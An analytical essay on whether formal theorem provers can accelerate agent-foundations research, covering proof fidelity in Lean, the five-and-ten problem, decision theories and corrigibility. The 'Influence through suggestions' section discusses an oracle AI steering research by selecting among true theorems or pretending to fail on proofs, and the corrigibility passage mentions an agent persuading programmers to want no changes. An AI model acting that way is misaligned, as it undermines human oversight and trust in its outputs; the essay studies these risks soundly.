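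Arbital credits the page to "Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al." and gives no date, so it is unclear whether the estimate reflects the 2016 work on logical induction. The first half of the page is a full dialogue, but the estimate appears in rough notes marked "Work in progress". The figure is a guess by someone who knew the work well, not a measurement of how researchers spent their time.

It is also a guess about a very restricted device. Alice's box returns one bit, which helps only people who have an exact statement and don't know whether it is provable. The box doesn't help anyone write out a proof of something they already believe, and it doesn't show the proof it found, whereas the prover proposed here does.

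Suppose proving theorems takes up a share s of a field's research time. If proofs became instant and nothing else changed, the field would move 1/(1 − s) times as fast. It would move about 11% faster if the share were 10%, and 2.5 times as fast if the share were 60%. Bob's estimate of a month saved in ten years implies a share of less than 1%.

### Where the work goes

The table divides research into five stages, with examples from the theory of programs that search for short proofs about each other.

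| Stage | Example | How people discover a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A program might cooperate because it can prove that its opponent will | The idea leads nowhere, or turns out to be several ideas |
| Definition | The formal system S, the length of a proof, the names of programs | The definition admits absurd cases or excludes clear ones |
| Conjecture | DupocBot defects against CupodBot, and CupodBot cooperates | Someone disproves it, or proves it too easily |
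| Proof | Exchanging the two actions everywhere in a proof | The kernel rejects it |
| Interpretation | What the result implies for real programs that can inspect each other | Real cases don't meet the assumptions |

A prover works on the fourth stage. Some of the field's history suggests that this stage takes more work than Bob acknowledges. The published answer for DIMCID against CooperateBot was wrong for four years, though one bit from Alice's box could have corrected it. Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem led to the grain-of-truth problem, a precisely stated question that nobody answered until 2016.

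These cases don't refute Bob, because the years that elapsed weren't all spent working on the problems. Nobody worked on DIMCID for four years, for example. For the grain-of-truth problem, a one-bit answer confirming that a suitable class of strategies exists would have been encouraging, but it wouldn't have described the class.

The 2026 work on game theory is better evidence. Language-model agents wrote most of its 159,000 lines of Lean, and much of that code went into a technical result that the 2022 paper had assumed. Researchers may therefore have spent little time on long proofs partly because they avoided them. Bob counts only the proofs his colleagues were waiting for, so he leaves out any they had already decided not to attempt.

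But the same project also supports his view, because people had to design S before they could give a prover an exact statement about DupocBot and CupodBot. The line count exaggerates how much work the prover saved, because a paper in ordinary prose would have omitted most of those lines.

Bob's estimate therefore seems plausible for MIRI's early work and a device that returns one bit, but it is probably too low for a prover that returns proofs and a field that now publishes lists of open problems. His underlying claim that thinking up the theorems takes longer than proving them is harder to dispute.

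### What cheap proofs change earlier on

The calculation above assumed that faster proofs leave the other stages unchanged. This is probably wrong, because people often discover that a definition is bad by trying to prove something with it.

Suppose a researcher wants to define a good player for the Prisoner's Dilemma and begins by requiring that no opponent can exploit it. DefectBot, which always defects, meets this requirement, so the researcher adds that the player must cooperate with its own copy. A program that cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own meets both requirements, even though it defects if a single comment differs. Anyone who knows the subject would think of these two examples, but the next flaw might take weeks to find. With a fast prover, the researcher could propose a theorem that should follow from the definition, such as "every good player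 cooperates with FairBot", and have a counterexample the same afternoon.

Mathematicians already use provers in this way. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements maintained at Google DeepMind, including 1,642 open conjectures. AlphaProof and similar systems regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the collection. When people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find mistakes in the Lean statements. A short proof of a conjecture that experts consider hard is therefore a good reason to check the Lean statement again.

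When proofs take little effort, people can also try many variants at once. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe what is probably the largest example so far, the Equational Theories Project. It studies laws such as x·y = y·x on sets with a single operation that combines two elements. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the participants asked whether the first implies the second, which makes 22,028,942 questions. People, automatic provers and programs that search for small counterexamples contributed answers, and Lean had verified every one by April 2025.

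A similar project for agent foundations might list all short conditions that a definition of a good player could include, and work out which ones imply others. The calculation with sixteen possible bots was a very small version of this. The project would show how the definitions are related without choosing among them, but a researcher who knows that two attractive conditions contradict each other can stop looking for a bot that satisfies both.

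A prover can also fill in part of a definition. Tsoukalas and colleagues used AlphaProof Nexus on an algorithm that minimizes one quantity while maximizing another. They let it change the algorithm's step schedule while it searched for a proof of how fast the algorithm converges. It found a new schedule and proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, improving on the previous bound. Someone working on bounded agents could likewise leave a proof budget or a probability threshold blank and ask the prover for any value that makes the theorem true.

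How much of this is practical depends on how hard the theorems are. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, chose these as the hardest and most interesting open ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other models solved none. So models can currently prove easy theorems and many forgotten ones at low cost, but not the ones experts most want. This limit matters less for testing definitions, because a bad definition often has a small counterexample. However, failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that a definition is good.

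### Machines that propose statements

If thinking up theorems is the slow part, machines could do that too. In 1996 Graffiti, an automatic conjecturing program, proposed a bound on the number of leaves in certain trees inside a graph, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it thirty years later. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest combining conjecturing and proving in a single loop.

An online post, *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, describes how such a loop could work for agent foundations. People would type in definitions but no proofs, starting from the axioms of set theory and building up to concepts such as gradients. A model would train by trying to prove or disprove random well-formed statements. People would then add a definition of computer programs, so that "will program X do Y?" becomes a mathematical question. Finally, they would describe a toy problem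 and have the system search for short programs that solve the problem and that the system can prove many short theorems about.

Left alone, this search would produce a lot of rubbish, since many theorems hold of a program that just returns its input. The post therefore suggests three filters:

- Ignore theorems that also hold for trivial programs.
- Ignore theorems with proofs of only a few lines.
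- Ignore theorems that a model with a tenth of the parameters can prove. The programmers would actually train the smaller model, so the main one wouldn't have to reason about a copy of itself.

People could also steer the search towards programs that resemble one they liked. The post reports no results, and the method's inventor doesn't expect the first version to work.

The filters remove trivial theorems but not irrelevant ones. A program made of ten unrelated parts would probably have many non-trivial theorems, none of which would help anyone understand agents. The search would also favour designs that are easy to prove things about. For instance, an agent that never modifies itself might score well because it avoids the Löbian obstacle, which is the problem that researchers care about.

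*Automated Theory Construction* is a working Lean project of this type, though it builds theories rather than programs. It starts with a small set of axioms, generates candidate statements near what it has already proved, and tries to prove them in Lean. It adds the statements it proves to the theory and turns failed attempts into revised problems for the next round. A written research agenda guides the choice of problems. The documentation recommends basing this agenda on a literature report from Gemini's research tool, so part of the guidance can also come from a machine.

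The project's published example is a long file of theorems about the Lambek calculus, a logic used to analyse grammar. After each run, a clean-up stage removes theorems that differ only in the names of their variables. All the theorems are proved, but the documentation doesn't mention any outside logician who has judged whether they are worth having.

The strongest evidence comes from *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (October 2026), in which Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues asked an agent for theorems about transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer contains attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input. The question was how many heads a one-layer transformer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits.

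The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, first simplified the problem. A head gives a position with bit x a weight of the form ρ·α^x. Since x is either 0 or 1, α^x equals 1 + (α − 1)x. The total weight and the weighted sum of the values are therefore both linear expressions in the bits, and each head contributes a ratio of two linear expressions whose denominator is always positive.

This gives a lower bound on the number of heads. Suppose the network has H heads and answers "yes" when its total score is positive. Multiplying the score by all H denominators doesn't change its sign, and the result is a polynomial of degree at most H. A function therefore needs at least as many heads as the lowest degree of any polynomial that is positive exactly when the answer is "yes". For functions that depend only on how many of the n bits are 1, the agent found that the exact number of heads needed is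 the number of times the answer changes as the count of 1s goes from 0 to n. For example, deciding whether the count is odd takes n heads, because the answer changes at every step.

The agent worked for about nine and a half hours without web access or further human input, and tried thirteen families of approaches. It developed the theory in prose and then took 22 minutes to formalize it in Lean. This run repeated an earlier successful one, whose results the agent couldn't see.

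Viswanathan and colleagues report that specifying the question and the model still took considerable human effort. Their instructions also listed the kinds of progress they wanted, including comparisons with classical measures of complexity and exact results for natural families of functions. The agent's main theorems are of these kinds. The agent chose the measure and the family and found the statements, but it didn't have to decide what would count as a good theorem.

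The researchers later asked for an explicit function that needs more heads than the lower bound requires. The agent found one with 128 bits and, after further requests, one with ten. People also selected the theorems to publish, and a Lean expert compared the formal statements with the intended claims.

Nobody outside the team seems to have assessed the results yet, but there is some indirect evidence that they are interesting, because two other groups were studying the same question at the time. One had found the same count for functions of the number of 1s, in a simpler model, and the other had proved the result about odd counts. This suggests the question was worth asking, though the researchers had chosen it themselves.

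The study is also good evidence for Bob's division of the work. Once people had written down the question, the theorems and proofs took less than a day, and the human effort went into the stages before and after. The study doesn't show that a non-agentic prover could have done the same, since the system was a general language model working in a loop towards a persistent goal.

An especially useful detail for agent foundations is that the agent wrote a new definition, describing heads as fractions, and proved that it gives the same number of heads as the original. If a machine proposes a definition and proves that it is equivalent to one people already accept, the kernel can check the proof, and people only have to judge whether the new definition is easier to work with. No such check exists for a definition of something that nobody has defined before.

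Timothy Chow sets a higher standard in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive. He thinks computers will need to form conjectures whose solutions produce tools for other problems, and that Erdős was famous largely for this ability. Graffiti's conjecture was correct, but nothing suggests that it changed how people approach other questions. The logical induction criterion did change this, because many desirable properties followed from it.

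### Influence through suggestions

Alice also proposes having the oracle suggest theorems, for example by showing researchers the form of a tiling agent. Bob finds this much more alarming than the box. An oracle that outlines a framework for AI and proves something about it could hide a dangerous flaw in the framework, and people might then build an AI based on it.

One of his examples is Pascal's Mugging. An agent that multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability may obey a stranger who promises an astronomically large reward, because even a tiny probability of such a reward outweighs everything else. A machine could propose an agent like this along with a correct proof that it maximizes expected value. The kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would leave out the danger that a stranger could exploit the agent this way.

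The machine's influence depends on how many acceptable answers it can choose from. Alice's box can only certify a theorem or fail to certify it. A machine that chooses freely among a million correct suggestions controls about twenty bits with each one, and researchers would ask for many. Requiring a proof rules out false suggestions, but the machine still chooses among the true ones.

*Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* gives two reasons to expect that its system wouldn't misuse this freedom. First, the system has little information about human psychology or the processor it runs on. Second, its training rewards it for answering questions, and it gains little by predicting which questions will come next or what they reveal about the people asking. These are good reasons if the model has seen only formal mathematics, but they don't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol,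 which knows a great deal about people and AI research. As with proof search, the best results so far come from systems that the safety argument doesn't cover.

The post also requires people to read the suggested programs without running them, and it recommends having no software installed that could run them. This prevents a program from doing harm directly, but it protects less against Bob's hidden flaw, which would take effect later, when people built something based on an idea that had convinced them.

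Researchers could instead reduce the machine's choice by asking, for example, for the first design in alphabetical order among the shortest ones that meet a specification. Only one answer is then correct, though proving that nothing shorter works may be much harder than finding a design. A comment on the Arbital page describes a way to recover an answer piece by piece, by asking whether any solution starts with 1, then whether any starts with 0, and so on. The commenter points out that an AI that sometimes declines to answer could still steer research by proving some theorems and pretending to fail on others. Even Alice's box has this freedom.

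This method needs a formal specification, so researchers can't use it to ask for an interesting theorem or a good concept. The risk also depends on what the machine suggests. A lemma is fairly safe, because people chose the theorem it helps to prove and it has no other use unless they give it one. An unexpected conjecture can redirect someone's research. Bob worries about a complete design for an agent, with its own definitions and theorem about why it is safe. Researchers could accept lemmas and equivalent definitions from a machine long before they trust it with designs.

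A machine can make bad suggestions without a hidden motive. A search that rewards provable theorems will tend to find agents that behave well under the theorem's assumptions but may behave badly when those assumptions fail. Readers have to check for cases the theorem leaves out, whether or not they trust the machine.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even when people choose the theorem, the Lean statement may not mean what they intended. Statement fidelity is how closely the Lean statement matches the intended meaning. The kernel can't measure this because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

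*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* uses the claim that every prime above 2 is odd to illustrate the problem. A careless translator might add the assumption that the prime equals 4. Lean would accept a proof, because no prime equals 4 and anything follows from an impossible assumption. The theorem would look right in a list of results but establish nothing about primes. A theorem that an agent is safe would be just as empty if no agent could meet all the theorem's assumptions.

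Lean's conventions can also cause trouble. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns arbitrary values where a function would normally be undefined. For example, it defines any real number divided by 0 as 0, and the logarithm of 0 as 0. A theorem about an agent's average payoff could therefore include a case with no games, in which the average would be 0.

*Formal Conjectures* divides unfaithful statements into three levels. At the translation level, the original is clear but the Lean version misstates it. At another level, the original is underspecified, leaving out something its readers would take for granted. At the source level, the original text isn't what its author intended. People have corrected 291 such statements in the collection. The two most common types of error account for 83% of the corrections, and both belong to the translation level.

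In Erdős problem 741, the ambiguous word was "density". The first part asks whether a set of numbers whose sums of two members have positive density can always be split into two subsets so that the sums within each subset also have positive density. The density of a set is its share of the first N numbers as N grows, but this share may keep rising and falling without approaching a limit. Upper density uses the highest level the share keeps returning to, and lower density uses the lowest.

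AlphaProof Nexus first resolved the version in which the share must approach a limit. The curators then changed the question to upper density, and the agent resolved that too. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the answer is no for the first version and yes for the second, while the version with lower density is still open. They also point out that the agent's nine solved statements come from seven Erdős problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

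In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle found a short Lean proof of Problem 124, and people announced that AI had solved a problem open for thirty years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied that someone who knew the problem should first check the statement. Bloom checked it and found that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which was about as hard as a competition problem, and its proof didn't seem to help with the harder one from the original paper.

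Later accounts disagree about what went wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) calls the Lean statement a misformalization that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an unintended extra assumption, which Aristotle's proof didn't use. Bloom thought the statement correctly captured something Erdős had asked in at least one place, but speculated that Erdős might have misstated it. If so, the error was in Erdős's text, and translating it into Lean more carefully wouldn't have helped.

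In another case, AlphaProof Nexus solved problem 57 from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems for real-valued functions. Green was available to clarify the problem, and he explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent couldn't immediately solve that version, but numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it worked.

People now use several safeguards against such mistakes:

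- Someone who knows both Lean and the subject reviews each statement. Bloom did this for every statement that a machine had formalized for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark.
- New definitions come with small theorems that ought to hold if the definition is right. These tests and other supporting results make up 36.4% of the Formal Conjectures collection.
- A language model translates the Lean statement back into prose, and people compare the result with the original.
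- Provers look for suspiciously easy proofs or disproofs before anyone relies on the statement.
- A program called Comparator checks that a submitted proof is for exactly the trusted statement, and that nobody has changed the definitions it uses.

It also helps to settle a theorem's statement before anyone has a proof. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used a statement that was already in the Formal Conjectures collection, with only technical changes, so OpenAI couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit its proof. Agent foundations could do the same with a shared list of open problems stated in Lean, including the bounded consistency problem.

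Fidelity is likely to be harder to achieve in agent foundations than in much of the mathematics that provers have attempted. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that conjectures about integer sequences carry relatively low risk because they usually involve only whole numbers and simple operations. Statements that rest on long chains of definitions, such as the theorems about DupocBot, carry more risk because a mistake anywhere in the chain can change what they mean.

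Small test theorems would still catch many mistakes. A library for bounded agents could require a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot when its budget is ten characters and defects when its budget is very large. If the first test failed, the definition of proof length would probably be wrong. Such tests work because people already know how these programs should behave. A new definition of a copy of an agent has fewer clear cases to test and no earlier text to compare it with, so a reviewer would first have to decide what the definition should mean.

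## Questions that resist formal statement

Some questions, such as what counts as a copy of an agent, have no formal statement yet that a prover could work on. We can identify such questions by asking whether anyone could write a formal statement whose proof or refutation would settle them.

A formal statement captures the original question only if accepting its proof leaves no good reason to go on disagreeing about that question. A statement can use the right words and still fail to do this. Anyone can define "copy" as "program with identical source code" and prove theorems about copies, but someone who thinks a program in another language could also be a copy will accept every theorem and still disagree about what counts as a copy.

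### Four kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | What a proof would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Already formal | Can the system S prove, in about n symbols, that it has no contradiction within n symbols? | The whole question |
| Formal once someone chooses a definition | Which modal agent is best? | Which agent scores highest against one list of opponents |
| Choosing the definition is the question | What counts as a copy of an agent? | Only what follows from a proposed answer |
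| Whether a theorem's assumptions hold of a real system | Will two companies' negotiating programs cooperate as two DupocBots do? | What they would do if they read each other's exact code and searched for proofs |

Someone who asks which modal agent is best may accept a different answer for each list of opponents. But proving a separate theorem for each definition of a copy doesn't help determine which definition an agent should use when it makes a choice, which is usually what people want to know when they ask what counts as a copy.

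### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a program that uses formal proofs to make this choice and gets it wrong.

Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it ends up with. The universe in this example is a second program, which outputs whatever the agent takes, so U always equals A. The agent has the source code of both programs and follows a short procedure:

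1. Search, up to some limit, for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

It seems the search should fail and leave the agent with the $10. But let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0", and consider the following argument.

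1. Suppose the search finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. The universe then outputs 5, so the part of P about taking the $5 is true.
3. The part about taking the $10 is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false.
4. So if the search finds a proof of P, then P is true. The formal system can prove this from the two programs.
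5. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P.
6. The system proves only true sentences, so P is true. If the agent took the $10, U would be 10 and P would be false. The agent therefore takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious, although it contains no error. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5.

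The online post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that "the agent proves P" could mean either that P has a proof or that the agent's search finds one. When the search limit is large, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that the proof is short enough for the search to find, as it does for DupocBot against its copy.

Without the limit, the calculation for modal agents leads to the same failure. Since U equals A, P is true exactly when the agent takes the $5, so we can write p for both. The agent takes the $5 if p is provable, which gives p ↔ □p. (The other sentences with x greater than y could be true only if the agent took neither bill, so they change nothing.) This is also the equation for FairBot against itself. Its solution is ⊤, so the agent takes the smaller bill by the same reasoning that makes two FairBots cooperate.

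More computing power makes the agent worse. If the limit is too small for any of these proofs, the agent takes the $10 by default.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because finding a proof can only lead the agent to take the $5. A fairer agent would search for proofs of what both actions lead to, shortest first, and take the better action. In this simple universe it takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But if we replace the universe with a program that provably does the same thing in a more complicated way, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

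### Repairing the agent

Whether a particular design avoids the mistake is also a formal question. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) credits Vladimir Slepnev with an agent that makes the mistake while using a sound proof system, and works out which other designs have the same weakness.

One design that avoids being misled by spurious proofs takes any action that it can prove will earn at least a fixed amount, say $7. It would take the $5 only if it proved that doing so earns at least $7. It would then earn only $5, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. By contrast, an agent that takes the $10 unless it can prove that another action is better has to reason about what taking the $10 would have earned. If it doesn't take the $10, a spurious proof can mislead it as before.

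One of Slepnev's repairs is the chicken rule. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. As a reply to the online post points out, an agent's actions differ from its knowledge of them, so a programmer can tell it to take the $10 if it proves that it takes the $5. A sound system then can't prove that the agent won't take the $10. This also rules out the spurious proof, because a proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, combined with the fact that it pays $10, would show that the agent doesn't take it. It is also a theorem that the agent takes the $10, as long as its first search allows slightly longer proofs than its second.

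Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs can make a similar mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes it for agents whose beliefs come from a logical inductor. A trader who bets that taking the $10 will turn out badly loses nothing as long as the agent never takes it, so the market can keep undervaluing the $10. One attempted fix is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, which gives it some evidence about actions it would normally avoid.

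But random trials can be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. Stealing once at random might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer can't predict it and may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. But an applicant who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job, so the random trials don't show the agent what would happen if it stole deliberately.

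What should the original agent have believed would happen if it took the $10, given that it wasn't going to? A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* traces the problem to using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of a counterfactual, such as "if I had taken the $10, I would be richer". Most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover logically impossible conditions, such as a fixed program returning a different output.

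People can still propose a rule and prove what it recommends. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that the agent compare modified copies of itself, each of which takes one fixed action at this decision. This makes the comparison well defined, and the agent takes the $10. However, if someone has already predicted what the original agent will do, replacing the agent with a modified copy doesn't change the prediction. We have to decide separately whether it should, and the five-and-ten problem doesn't help us decide.

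Demski and Garrabrant explain that the right answer still looks so easy because people who see one agent fail imagine putting another in its place. To imagine this, they must already have divided the world into an agent and a universe with a hole for it, and that division is most of what a solution has to work out. "This agent takes the $5" and "the agent with the chicken rule takes the $10" are both theorems, but nothing in either program could make "the agent should have used these counterfactuals" a theorem.

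### Newcomb's problem

The choice of counterfactuals has larger consequences when someone is predicting the agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a well-known example, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already prepared the closed box and left. The box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

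The three theories that Yudkowsky and Soares compare all choose the action a with the highest expected value,

V(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · v(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, v(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is its probability in a hypothetical situation where the agent takes action a. They differ in how the agent should construct that situation.

- In evidential decision theory, P(a ↪ o) is the ordinary probability of o given a. If the agent takes one box, it probably contains the million, so the choice is worth 99% of $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both gives a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which is worth $11,000. She takes one box.
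- In causal decision theory, the agent changes her action and whatever it causes, and holds everything else fixed. The closed box is full with the same probability whatever she does, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. She takes both.
- In functional decision theory, the agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function. She changes that output together with everything that depends on it. The prediction depends on it because the predictor worked out what the same function would return. The values are again $990,000 and $11,000, and she takes one box.

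The evidential and functional theories agree here, but they are not the same. In another standard problem, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also usually gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The evidential theory in its standard form advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. In a third problem, a driver will rescue someone from the desert only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

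| Problem | Evidential theory | Causal theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Don't smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Hitchhiker in the desert | Don't pay on arrival, so the driver leaves him | Don't pay on arrival, so the driver leaves him | Pay, and so get the lift |

Functional decision theory requires an agent to imagine her decision function returning a different output, a notion that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they can't define. They compare the agent and her predictor to two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048. Both show 7,336, even if they are on opposite sides of the world. A different output from the agent's decision function is as impossible as a different sum.

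Yudkowsky and Soares first state their theory using an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns what the world would be like if it were true. For example, it could give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. It isn't clear how to define this operator, so they instead give the agent a graph showing which facts depend on the output of her decision function. She can then use Judea Pearl's method for causal graphs, which sets one variable and recalculates everything downstream. Pearl also showed how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but in 2017 there was no comparable treatment of logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

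Given a graph with an arrow from the decision function to the prediction, a prover can show that the agent takes one box. Without that arrow, the closed box is full with the same probability whatever she chooses, and the prover can show just as rigorously that she takes both. Neither proof helps decide whether to include the arrow. The case for including it is strong if the prediction comes from an exact simulation of the agent. It is less clear what to do if it comes from a program that matches her choices only 98% of the time, a puzzle that Soares and Fallenstein raised in 2014.

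### Could a theorem show which theory is right?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for the functional theory is that agents who follow it end up better off. Proving this as a theorem would require restricting the class of problems, because no theory does best in all of them. Even a rule that picks the first action in alphabetical order does well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand and not on how she decides. They hadn't found a fair problem in which a rival theory did better, but they had no formal definition of fairness.

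Defining a fair game as one whose outcome depends only on the player's action doesn't work. Suppose Fiona follows functional decision theory, and a game punishes everyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona. This game meets the definition, yet Fiona always loses. A prover might well find a counterexample like this by itself, but to repair the definition, someone has to explain in general terms why the game is unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, a causal decision theorist, in the game "act differently from Carl", but they don't know how to find the corresponding game in every case.

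If somebody solves this and proves that the functional theory does best in every fair problem, a causal decision theorist could accept the proof without changing their mind. James Joyce, who defends the causal theory, argues that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, so being poorer afterwards doesn't show that someone chose badly. Both sides already agree about who usually gets the million. They dispute whether a rational choice is the one that successful agents predictably make, or the one that gets the most money given what the boxes already contain.

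Joyce also proved a substantial theorem about rational choice. Very roughly, if an agent's preferences and beliefs about hypothetical situations meet certain conditions, she will want to maximize expected value. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, the theorem covers all three theories, because it leaves open which hypothetical situations she should consider. It therefore doesn't settle which theory is right.

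Proofs can still give reason to doubt a decision theory by showing what it implies in awkward cases. In one case, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin whose result Death can't predict. Basing his choice on it would give him a 50% chance of surviving, which he values at $1,000,000. If he is a causal decision theorist, he holds Death's location fixed when he compares the cities, so he already acts as if he had at least a 50% chance. He therefore declines the coin, although he knows that Death will find him without it.

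The functional theory has awkward cases too. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people she predicts will pay her $1,000, and a victim who refuses to pay loses $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying. A follower of the functional theory therefore refuses even after being threatened, when she knows that the prediction was wrong and that she is about to lose the million. A prover could confirm both calculations, but people who disagree about which result is absurd and which is merely strange would still disagree about which theory to reject.

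### Embedded agency and corrigibility

Decision theory is one of four areas in *Embedded Agency*. The others are how an agent can model a world larger than itself, how it can build successors it has reason to trust, and how it can keep its parts from working against it. Each contains both theorems and questions that resist formal statement.

An agent's model of the world may change so much that its goal no longer makes sense. For example, an agent with a goal about tables and chairs might adopt a theory that includes only particles. A prover could check whether a proposed translation of the goal into the new theory has some stated property. But people would first have to decide which property makes the translated goal the same as the original goal, and that is the question they were trying to answer.

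One useful result for trusted successors and tools concerns an agent that optimizes only moderately. Suppose an imperfect measure of how good actions are has an average error of at most c over some collection of possible actions. The agent ranks the actions by the measure and picks at random from the best fraction f. In the worst case, all the error is in that fraction, so the agent overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. If the average error is $1 and the agent picks from the top 1%, the limit is $100. The proof takes a few lines, but it doesn't show where to find a collection of actions with a known average error, because that depends on facts about the world.

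When an agent searches for a program to do part of its work, the program it finds may have a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant prove a discouraging result about a simple case, in which we want a program that outputs only 1s and can test it only by watching it run. A bad program may output 1s for a very long time before its first 0. To be certain that a program of length L is good, we might have to watch for a number of steps that grows faster with L than any computable function. To prove something similar about hidden optimizers, we would first need to define an optimizer. Demski and Garrabrant describe one as any algorithm that can "naturally" be interpreted as doing "significant" work to find something that scores highly, but deciding what counts as natural or significant takes judgment.

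An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct or modify it, or even helps them, despite having a reason to resist. We might first try defining a corrigible agent as one that never prevents its programmers from changing it. An agent could satisfy this definition by persuading the programmers not to want any changes. Forbidding persuasion would also stop it from warning them that a planned change contains a mistake. If someone had formalized "prevent" and "persuade", a prover could quickly produce cases like these, but it couldn't work out which kinds of influence people ought to accept.

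### Which judgments are left

Answering the questions that a prover can't take as input seems to involve conceptual taste, knowledge of the actual world, and knowledge of oneself as an agent. Conceptual taste is the ability to tell a good definition from a bad one. Knowledge of oneself as an agent includes knowing which thing in the world one is and what one wants.

Choosing counterfactuals for the five-and-ten problem and defining fairness mostly require conceptual taste. People have some, but it isn't very reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Many people would take both boxes but would pay a driver who had rescued them from the desert, although the two problems have exactly the same structure.

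Language models don't yet seem to be a good substitute. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, an online discussion from 2026, one researcher reports that models are good at finding known facts and can sometimes combine a few of them into a dense proof, but are almost always useless for anything novel. Asked about newer models, a colleague said that they were better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, and that it was too early to judge the rest. These impressions come from one small team and concern general models rather than provers.

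Applying a theorem requires knowledge of the world. To use the result about moderate optimization, someone has to estimate the average error. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to know whether the predictor studied her reasoning or only noticed a correlation, as in the smoking lesion problem. People can often find such things out for existing systems, but neither a person nor a prover can observe more powerful AI systems that nobody has built. Corrigibility requires taste as well as knowledge of the world, because an agent needs a good account of what counts as listening and also has to identify the people it should listen to.

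Self-knowledge matters most for the proposal because a non-agentic prover lacks it by design. An agent facing Newcomb's predictor needs it to recognize that the reasoning the predictor studied is her own, but a researcher analysing the problem does not. Yudkowsky and Soares use the ordinary mathematics of self-reference to construct a graph for their example agent, Fiona, that includes a variable for the output of her own algorithm. A prover can reason about that graph without being the agent who uses it.

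Researchers use their own experience of making choices as evidence. Demski and Garrabrant note that people easily take the $10, even when they know in advance that they will, and conclude that human decision-making does something that formal agents don't yet capture. A person can supply this evidence, though introspection doesn't reveal the method behind it. The prover doesn't need the experience, because once someone turns the idea into a definition, the proofs no longer depend on where it came from. Researchers also need to know their own purposes to decide which questions are worth asking, and a person can do this too.

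### Do such questions become formal over time?

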